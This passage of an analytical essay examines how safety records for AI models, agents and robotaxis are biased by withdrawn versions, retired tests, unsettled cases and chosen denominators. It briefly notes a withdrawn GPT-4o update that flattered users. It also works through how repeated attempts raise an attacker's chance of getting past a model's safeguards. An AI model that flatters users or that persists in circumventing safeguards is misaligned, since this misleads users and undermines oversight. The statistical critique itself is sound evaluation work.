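The withdrawn versions also look worse than they are. They account for all of the roughly 55 failures, in about 3,600 uses, a rate of 1.5%, but their true average is 0.88% because about five are good versions that were unlucky. Only the full record of 55 failures in 10,000 uses gives the correct average for the 100 versions.

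Assigning the survivors the original 0.55% would overcorrect, since passing the trial is some evidence of quality. *Inference About Survivors*, a finance paper, argues that the usual corrections for survival are generally too severe, and that survival should affect an estimate more when the uncertainty about different assets has a common source. Versions of one AI model share much of their training, so failures in the discarded versions probably tell us something about the one the developer kept.

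### Discarded and unreleased models

AI developers routinely discard versions of their models. They save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, during training and try out variants before choosing one to release. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release".

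Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a model it calls Model 2, which the company had no plans to release but its staff were using heavily for coding and other work. The report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

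Model 2 was not on the market, but unlike a closed fund, it had done better on this test than the released model. A record limited to released models would have understated how close Anthropic's systems had come to doing its researchers' work. Mowshowitz saw plausible good reasons for keeping the model inside the company. It might have been specialised for internal tasks, or too capable or dangerous to release.

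Anthropic avoided a serious omission by including Model 2. Its policy might have permitted that omission, since it requires risk reports to cover only some internal models. But readers can't repeat the calculation above from the word "many". They would need the number of exploratory versions that Anthropic tested and its reasons for dropping each one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had an appendix listing all Claude models by release date, which is a good sampling frame for released models. A version like Model 2 has no release date, so it would need a separate list.

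The same gap affects arguments that rely on the good behaviour of earlier models. Axios reported in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) that Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested largely on its similarity to widely used predecessors. Anthropic had itself chosen to release all of those predecessors.

Products released to the public can later disappear from safety comparisons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong, so this failure stayed on record, but a comparison of the models available a month later would not have included the withdrawn version. A safety table of today's robotaxi services would likewise leave out an entire company, Cruise, whose robotaxi programme General Motors stopped funding in December 2024.

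### Retired tests and fixed tests

Developers also retire tests, usually because the tests are saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them. Retiring a saturated test makes sense, but the effect on the record depends on what the test measures. If it measures good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, the developer drops its best results, and the remaining record makes its models look worse than they are.

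Replacing tests of dangerous abilities once models pass them can hide how much those abilities have grown. Suppose a developer uses ten such tests, and each new model passes two that its predecessor failed. After every release, the developer replaces those two with harder ones. After five releases, models have passed ten different tests, but every report has shown the same reassuring result of two passes out of ten.

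Something similar has happened with tests of whether AI could automate AI research. By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 report, most of its tests of autonomy were saturated, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The best task-based tests of automated research were saturated in the August report too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog rud.is. Sixteen employees are a small group with a stake in the answer, and readers can't compare their opinions with the scores of earlier models, though staff who use a model every day may notice things that a fixed test misses. If the old tests stayed in the report, marked as saturated, readers could at least see which abilities the models had already acquired.

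The opposite practice, keeping one test and retraining the model until it passes, can also give a false picture. Let c be the share of failures in real use that are of a kind the test covers, and suppose that retraining removes all of those. Let g be the share of the other failures that it happens to remove as well. Then

remaining failure rate = original rate × (1 − c) × (1 − g)

If a model's original failure rate is 5% and retraining fixes the 30% of failures that a test covers, the remaining rate depends on g, the share of the other failures that retraining also fixes. The remaining rate is 3.5% when g is zero and 1.75% when g is one half, but the model passes the test perfectly in both cases. If retraining causes new failures, g can be negative. Singh and colleagues saw similarly uneven gains when they trained a model mostly on Arena data. To estimate g, a developer needs a second test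 that was not used in the retraining.

### Withdrawal as good engineering

An engineer might reply that this is how safety work should be done. Airlines ground faulty aircraft, and drug companies abandon compounds that harm patients in trials. A developer that withdraws 36 versions has made its product safer, and customers have little use for the failure rate of a model they can't buy. If developers expected criticism for every version they dropped, they might test less or keep weak versions in service.

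The reply is right about the fall from 0.55% to 0.36%, but the fall does not justify reporting zero. That would require results collected after the developer chose which versions to keep, because the earlier results show only that those versions passed the trial. Readers who want to check the gain also need to know how many versions entered the trial, what rule the developer used to withdraw them, and how many uses and failures each had before withdrawal. A list of names alone would repeat the fault in the fund database. The developer would need to include only versions that went through a safety test or that staff or customers used, since a training run can produce thousands of checkpoints that nobody ever tests.

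A developer that cites its record as evidence about its next model has to count the withdrawn versions too. In the example, a new version comes from the same process as the original 100, so its expected failure rate is 0.55% before the trial and 0.36% if it passes. The reply applies only to versions that people have stopped using. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 every day, so it could still fail and cause harm even though no customer had access.

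## Counting only the cases that have been settled

The record is unfinished for a model still in use, a task still running, or an incident still under investigation. Most records leave such cases out until their outcomes are known. This doesn't bias the record if good and bad outcomes become known equally fast. If one kind becomes known sooner, the record contains too much of it, which is resolution-dependent selection. Unlike closed funds or withdrawn models, the missing cases are usually added eventually, but people make decisions before then.

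### Forecasts that come true early

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within ten years. Half of the events will happen, at times spread evenly over the decade. After two years, ten events have happened, so ten questions have settled as yes. None has settled as no, because the other ninety events could still happen.

Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score:

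Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. After two years, someone who always says 90% has a score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and someone who always says 50% has 0.25. Their scores are the same after nine years, when 45 questions have settled, all as yes. After ten years all the questions have settled, half of them as no. The first forecaster now averages (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 and the second still has 0.25, so the ranking was wrong until the final deadline.

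Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts still looked too low at every date before the last deadline. Lehmann then examined 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 had deadlines after the day of data collection, but including them raised the frequency of yes answers, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. All 35 events had happened, so the shift could only be upward, but it is large for 1.7% of the questions. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

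Some questions can be settled early only if the answer is no. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A yes was impossible before 2026, so a model tested in 2025 could deduce from the date that the answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had also settled early, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" In another set the share was at least 10%.

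Paleka and colleagues had no proof that this had inflated any model's score, but it could matter. A model that would otherwise average 0.20 would average 0.18 if it deduced the answers to a tenth of the questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that the gap between the best model and expert human forecasters was also 0.02.

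Researchers still build tests from settled questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 markets from more than 600,000 that had settled on the betting site Polymarket. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) chose its question dates partly to get as many settled questions as possible. Neither choice causes this bias if every question in the sample has passed its deadline.

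*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects forecasts before anyone knows the answers. Half of its questions come from datasets and have fixed dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Each of these questions is settled on its date whether the answer is yes or no, so the early results don't favour either answer, although they do favour short-range questions.

This became an issue in a 2026 dispute over whether AI had caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary list. That list uses only dataset questions, and an entry typically appears on it after about ten days. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters'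 services, had already compared citing this list as evidence of parity to grading a student only on the multiple-choice section of an exam. Entries appear on the institute's main list after 50 days, and that list also includes questions from prediction markets. It too showed several AI systems statistically level with the superforecasters, but the institute warned that results may shift as more questions settle.

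Some of the human results are also unfinished. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that only 57 had settled by August 2026. Their score compares their error with the market's on the same questions, which removes any bias that affects both equally, but the other 33 questions could still change it.

Metaculus runs contests between AI and professional forecasters on questions due within a few months. The short deadlines avoid most of the problem, but the results reveal little about long-range forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the latest contest, a difference well within the range of chance.

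### Tasks that fail slowly

Reliability records have the same weakness when failures take longer than successes. Suppose an agent begins 100 tasks at once. It completes 70 within an hour, and the other 30 run until they hit a five-hour limit and fail. A report written after one hour can truthfully include the result that 70 of 70 finished tasks succeeded, but the success rate is 70% once all 100 tasks have ended.

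Failed runs tend to be longer, at least when measured in steps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that three coding agents took between 12.6% and 82.5% more steps when they failed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) also found that every agent took more steps when it failed, by 14% to 112%. But when it compared agents on the same task, the successful runs were about 10% longer. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take longer whatever the outcome. An early report that counts only finished runs from a mix of easy and hard tasks will therefore overstate the agent's success rate, even if failure doesn't make a run longer on any given task.

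The effect also depends on the agent and on the rules for ending a run. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer on three of four test sets. The fourth ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than use a tool. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test that uses chemistry simulations, more than 60% of the strongest agents' failures ran to the 24-step limit. For some mid-ranking agents, which settled on wrong answers early, the figure was under 10%. A weaker agent reached the limit without giving an answer on 117 of 200 questions. An early report would therefore leave out many failures by the strongest agents and by this weaker one, but fewer by the agents in between.

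Coding agents on real software projects submit their changes as pull requests, which maintainers can merge into the project's code or close. Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that projects merged 82.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, with a median decision time of under an hour, and 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot, with a median of 13 hours. This pattern would be expected if merges are quicker than rejections, although the comparison is between agents, not outcomes. If projects made half of their merges within an hour but only a fifth of their rejections, r_F / r_S in the reporting-odds formula would be 0.2 / 0.5, and a record that stopped one hour after each submission would show 40% of the true odds of rejection.

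### Late incidents, slow harms and invalid runs

Incidents also reach the record late. Anthropic, for example, discovered one incident months after it happened. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents every quarter, of which 25 are on record by the end of that quarter, 60 by the end of the next, 80 by the end of the third and 95 by the end of the fourth. A report at the end of the year would show 95, 80, 60 and 25 incidents for the four quarters, an apparent fall of about 74%, even though the number of incidents had stayed the same.

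Insurers face the same problem with late claims. They correct for it by dividing the number of claims received so far by the share that normally arrives in that time. In this example, 25 / 0.25 gives the correct total of 100. The correction fails if reporting slows down. If only 15 of the latest incidents are reported on time, the estimate falls to 60, and the developer seems to have improved.

Growth makes the error persist. Suppose successes settle at once, failures take d months, and use of the product doubles every T months. The failures now entering the record date from a time when fewer people used the product, so

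reported odds of failure = true odds × 2^(−d/T)

If investigations take six months and use doubles every six months, a true failure rate of 5% appears as about 2.6%. Counting for longer does not correct this error while use keeps doubling at that rate.

Some harms take longer to appear than a model stays on the market. A security flaw in agent-written code may do no damage until an attacker finds it, and the effects of relying on a chatbot for company might take years to show. If a developer replaces its model every six months and a harm takes two years to appear, the developer can always truthfully report no known cases from its current model, because the harm becomes visible only when the model that caused it is four generations old.

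Researchers often have good reasons to stop tracking outcomes early. Nachuma and Zibran found that projects had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests in their sample. They chose not to use later reversals as a main outcome because projects also undo changes for reasons unrelated to defects. As a result, a change that broke something a month later still counts as merged. Many merges also happen too fast for careful review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were accepted within six minutes.

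A team can also remove a case from the record after seeing its result. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 runs. The team inspects the failures, finds that a faulty test environment caused eight of them, and excludes those eight as invalid. That leaves 12 failures in 92 runs, or 13%. Every exclusion may be correct, but nobody inspected the 80 successes, in which the same environment might have accepted wrong answers. If 16 of those were invalid too, the failure rate among valid runs would be 12 in 76, or 16%. To avoid this, the team could have someone who can't see the results apply the same exclusion rule to every run, and then publish the number excluded.

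Forecasting researchers also have to choose which questions to score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) excluded questions without a clear answer. This is reasonable, but the excluded questions may differ from the rest. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks about extreme events in simulated worlds and selects its questions before any outcome is drawn, because scoring only the extreme events that happened rewards forecasters who exaggerate. ForecastBench fills in a neutral forecast when a model skips a question, so a model cannot remove a hard question from its record by skipping it.

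### Fixed groups and fixed dates

The simplest correction is to decide in advance which cases to count and when to judge them. For example, a developer could list every task begun in the first week of March, wait until the longest could have ended, and then score them all. For the 100 agent tasks, that means waiting five hours.

Lehmann and Paleka and colleagues recommend a similar rule for forecasts, which is to keep a question only if every possible answer could be known by now. After two years, this rule would remove all 100 questions in the example, including the ten that had settled. Removing those ten is reasonable because they were misleading evidence about the ten-year forecasts.

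Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for the probability of the event in each year. Suppose both forecasters in the example spread their probabilities evenly over the decade. The one who said 90% then gave each event an 18% chance of happening within two years, and the other gave it 10%. Ten of the 100 events happened in that time, so the scores after two years are 0.096 and 0.090. The ranking is correct eight years sooner, although the margin is small.

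### Best and worst cases

A developer that has to report early can list open cases as open. If S of N cases have succeeded and O are still open, then

S / N ≤ final success rate ≤ (S + O) / N

After one hour, the results show that the agent's final success rate must be between 70% and 100%. This range is less impressive than 70 out of 70, but it holds however the open tasks turn out.

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate these bounds for 8,106 bug-fix pull requests by five coding agents. The table shows how the merged share changes with different ways of counting the pull requests that are still open.

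| Agent | Still open | Settled fixes only | If projects reject all open fixes | If projects merge all open fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 4.2% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 11.2% | 77.0% | 68.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude Code | 20.9% | 72.5% | 57.4% | 78.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 21.8% | 54.2% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Devin | 3.0% | 44.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% |

Alam and colleagues divided merged fixes by all fixes, which put Copilot slightly behind Devin. Counting only settled fixes would put Copilot ten points ahead. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) used that method on another sample and reported an acceptance rate of 83.8%. The bounds on Copilot's and Devin's final rates overlap, so these data cannot show which will be higher.

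Which cases count as settled depends partly on how projects handle inactive fixes. The researchers examined 50 of Devin's unmerged fixes and found that projects had closed 27 automatically for inactivity. Without automatic closure, those fixes might still be open.

Another option is to give open cases a provisional score. ForecastBench originally scored forecasts on open market questions against the latest forecast from the market's users. This keeps every question in the record, but it rewards a model for agreeing with the crowd. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts.

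### Estimating how open cases will end

If cases began at different times, the older ones can show how the newer ones may end. A cumulative incidence estimate divides the time since each case began into periods, and calculates for each period

added failure rate = share still open at the start × (failures during the period / open cases followed through it)

The estimated failure rate is the sum over all periods. Suppose the agent began 100 tasks five hours ago and another 100 one hour ago, both with the pattern described above. Counting only settled tasks gives 30 failures in 170, or 18%. In the first hour after starting, 140 of the 200 tasks succeeded and none failed, so 30% remained open. The developer has followed only the 30 older tasks beyond the first hour, and all of them failed. The estimate is therefore 30% × 30/30 = 30%, which is correct.

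Statisticians call a case censored if observation stops before its outcome is known. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) used a common tool for censored data, the Kaplan–Meier curve, to show how long pull requests wait for a decision. This works because any decision counts as the end. The curve can be badly wrong if an analyst uses it to estimate failures alone and treats successes as censored, because the method assumes that a censored task might still fail, and a task that has succeeded cannot. In the example, the only tasks left after the first hour are ones that will fail, so the curve would put the failure rate at 100%.

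Both methods also assume that cases which are no longer tracked have the same prospects as those that remain. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks succeed within an hour, and an operator then cancels the 15 open tasks that look most hopeless. Of the other 15, five fail and ten succeed. Treating the cancelled tasks as ordinary censored data gives an estimated failure rate of 30% × 5/15 = 10%. If all the cancelled tasks would have failed, the true rate is 20%. The best-case and worst-case bounds, 5% and 20%, include this possibility. Incident investigations may have the same problem, since a case that stays open for a year may be more serious than one that staff close in a week.

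Older cases are also a poor guide to newer ones that involve a different model or harder tasks. Lehmann points out that forecasts may concern unrelated events, so an earthquake that has already happened is little help in predicting when a treaty will be signed. And no estimate can cover failures that take longer to appear than the time since the oldest case began. If the agent had begun all its tasks an hour ago, the data would contain no failures and could not be used to predict the 30 that were coming.

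## Rates without a usable denominator

Even if a company follows every case to its end and publishes all twelve of its failures, readers can't tell whether twelve is a lot unless they know the exposure. Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred, measured in miles, runs or conversations, for example. Denominator hiding means reporting failures or successes without the exposure, or with an exposure chosen to make the record look better.

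The simplest way to report failures without a usable denominator is to omit how much the system was used. A company with 12 failures in 10,000 runs has a failure rate of 0.12%, and one with 40 failures in 200,000 runs has a rate of 0.02%. If both publish only the number of failures, the second company looks more than three times as dangerous, even though its failure rate is lower.

A company can also choose a unit of exposure that makes the rate look small. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists three units for AI in hospitals: each system output, each clinical decision the system informs, and each patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose a system contributes to 5 injuries in 1,000 encounters, and each encounter involves 10 such decisions and 200 outputs. The injury rate is then 0.5% per encounter, 0.05% per decision and 0.0025% per output.

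A company can make its product look safer by comparing it with a group whose exposure is different. Suppose its driving software and human drivers both crash once every 1.5 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads. If the software drives 80% of its miles on highways and the humans drive 40%, the software has 0.93 crashes per million miles and the humans have 1.47. The company can truthfully report 36% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, although its software is no safer on either type of road.

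### Crash reports without miles

No national rule in the United States makes companies report how many miles their automated vehicles drive. Companies do count these miles, and because miles are easy to count, Santoro calls automated vehicles the one area of AI where the lack of a denominator is largely not a problem. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. It did not ask for mileage, because it mainly wanted to find defects and order recalls.

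Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used these reports in *Rise of the machines* to study vehicles that can drive themselves without a human on board. They had to discard most of the reports before they could calculate a rate.

| Reports from July 2021 to December 2024 | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
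| Crashes on public roads, with automation engaged and enough detail to judge | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes in driverless operation | 105 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 64 |

The other 41 driverless crashes involved Cruise. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it voluntarily discloses its mileage. Cruise would have needed about 32 million driverless miles to match Waymo's rate.

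When a company doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders have to estimate it. Fortune (2026) divided the estimated 800,000 miles driven by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin by their 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for the average American driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, so chance doesn't explain the whole gap. Different definitions of a crash might explain it, since Tesla bases its figure for minor collisions partly on data from its own cars.

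Even when companies publish their mileage, their rates are not comparable. California used to collect both miles and disengagements (occasions when a test vehicle left automated mode) from companies testing on its roads. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. A company that tested on hard streets would therefore tend to have more disengagements per mile than one that tested on easy streets.

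### The insurers' study of Waymo

Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, and about a third of those that cause injury. Waymo has had to report even light contact. To make the two records comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They counted "maybe" as yes, which raised Waymo's crash count. For human drivers they used police records from the same urban areas, leaving out interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

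Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, while human drivers had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on 14 crashes.

The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two Waymo crashes. The overall human rate gives the most weight to the places where people drive the most. Weighting each city by Waymo's miles instead gives a reduction of about 67%, so the mix of cities makes little difference.

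The researchers' judgements about which crashes to count matter more. According to the federal reports, police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor to report, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clear ones. If the same shares applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, police would have been involved in about 83 of them. Using that figure instead of 64 would make the reduction 59%. Waymo also supplied the mileage, but the company would have had to overstate it about threefold to account for the whole difference.

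### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 and showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its three main adjustments to the human crash rate are leaving out freeways, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raising the injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

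The table compares its injury crashes per million miles with those in the IIHS study, which covered an earlier period.

| City | IIHS: Waymo / humans | Reduction | Waymo's page: Waymo / humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| All locations | 0.28 / 1.49 | 81% | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% |

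The overall reductions are almost identical, but this is partly a coincidence. Waymo's rates for its own cars are about twice those in the IIHS study, probably because Waymo counts any alleged injury, however minor. Its rate for human drivers in San Francisco is five times the IIHS rate. The adjustment for unreported crashes raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5 (1 / 0.68). Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since Waymo weights the human rate towards the areas it serves, while IIHS used the whole urban area.

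Waymo's overall reduction would be 74% without the adjustment for unreported crashes. Some adjustment is reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit every city. It does not adjust its comparisons for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look about 75% more dangerous than they are.

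Many of Waymo's cars have nobody inside to be hurt, including 31 of the 64 that crashed in the IIHS study. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone involved in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, the same reduction it reports for injuries, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

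Waymo's publicity can still emphasise its most favourable result. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, the company says its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the 95% reduction in serious injuries shown on its page, but the reduction in all injuries would make them only five to six times safer. The serious-injury figure is also based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in those three, the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

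Waymo says it designed its research to comply with the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, a set of recommendations for studies that compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Its recommendations include matching crash definitions, places, road types and driving conditions, and accounting for differences in reporting. The checklist's lead author, John Scanlon, also led the research behind the human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison, so the checklist is not wholly independent of Waymo.

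The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one vehicle drives 1,000,000 miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for human drivers, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for human drivers. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than the human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence. The operator usually has the best exposure data but also has a stake in the result. Waymo reduces this problem by publishing its miles by location and the identifiers of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

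### Tesla's safety reports

Tesla reports how many miles its cars drive per collision with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its driver-assistance system. In November 2025 it advertised "7x fewer major collisions". Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, criticised the comparison in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, noting that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features. On highways, FSD's 8.9 million miles per major collision is 5.9 times the national average, but only 1.8 times the figure for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic braking.

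He also objected to what Tesla counts as a crash. Tesla mostly counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, while the national figure includes crashes where a car was towed away but no airbag deployed. A crash counts against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. A very severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

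A third group of objections concerns where people use FSD. Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear, and drivers probably use the system more on easier roads. Koopman tried to show a problem with the highway figures by comparing Tesla's collision rates on highways and other roads with national death rates on rural and urban roads. This argument is weaker because the two sets of rates categorize roads differently, and one counts major collisions while the other counts deaths.

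Tesla calculates its national average by dividing all the miles driven in the United States by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. The government data have no matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla uses the proportions from its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may raise or lower the average, and argues that the most direct comparison is between its own cars with and without FSD. That comparison avoids many differences in how crashes are recorded, but drivers still choose when to switch FSD on.

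Tesla's figures also suggest that something other than software separates its cars from the national average. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists 250 major collisions in about 214 million miles for manually driven Teslas without active safety features, or one every 855,000 miles. The figure for all American drivers is one every 660,000 miles. Koopman says these Teslas date from before 2014, so neither FSD nor newer safety technology can explain why they crash 23% less often per mile. The difference must come from the drivers, the roads, the cars' basic design or the definition of a collision.

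A changing mix of roads can also make trends misleading, sometimes to Tesla's disadvantage. In a critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) calculated that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the national rates Tesla used in 2025, that shift would raise major collisions per mile by about 7%, even if driving on each type of road stayed equally safe.

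According to Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, a Reuters review found that Tesla had also presented its self-published figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, and researchers called them misleading. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of its evidence for Europe, reports more than 793,000 test miles with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That count depends on someone deciding which collisions were due to the system, and the decision can change a rate greatly. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. Counting only those 10, but still counting every human crash, would have raised the reduction from 68% to 95%.

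### Comparing crashes without knowing the miles

Some questions can be answered without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types in the federal reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes, so it could include every company that files reports. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large.

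These shares don't measure how often the vehicles crash. If 10 of a company's 100 crashes involve a single vehicle, and other drivers then rear-end its cars 100 times, the single-vehicle share falls from 10% to 5% without any improvement in the company's driving. Jang acknowledges this limit.

Jang also found problems that could distort a study of crash severity. The automated vehicle alone was towed in 791 crashes, while its crash partner was towed in 159. Operators often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving, even if the damage is slight, so towing is a poor measure of severity for these vehicles. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in injuries between crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles.

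The companies' wording also affected the results. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Jang therefore used the contact data to determine which vehicle hit the other.

### Attempts and campaigns

For a language model, the choice of unit can have an even larger effect. Suppose an attack on its safeguards succeeds 1% of the time. A determined attacker can try again, and if the attempts are independent,

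chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, a 1% rate per attempt becomes a 63% rate per campaign.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A developer and a critic can both be truthful when one reports the 1% rate per attempt and the other reports the 63% rate per campaign. The first rate is more useful for estimating how often a single bad request will get through, and the second for judging protection against someone who keeps trying.

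The formula can overstate the danger because attempts are rarely independent. If half of all attackers succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never succeed, the average is still 1% per attempt, but only 43% of attackers succeed within 100 attempts. If 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating a prompt doesn't help. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. A developer could measure the rate per campaign directly by giving testers a fixed number of attempts and reporting how many testers succeeded.

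### Small shares of many users

A small percentage can also represent many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups can overlap. OpenAI described such conversations as extremely rare. Raicu pointed out that the company's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society converted the percentages into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

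OpenAI also gave shares of messages, which were smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts. The suicide figures for messages and users also differ in definition, because only the message figure includes implicit signs. Because the 1.2 million figure is weekly, the number of people affected in a year could be much larger, or not much larger if the same people return each week.

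These figures describe users, and calculating the model's failure rate would require knowing how many of these conversations it handled badly. OpenAI said its update had reduced undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but did not give the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, the first would leave 42,000 bad responses a week and the second 4,200.

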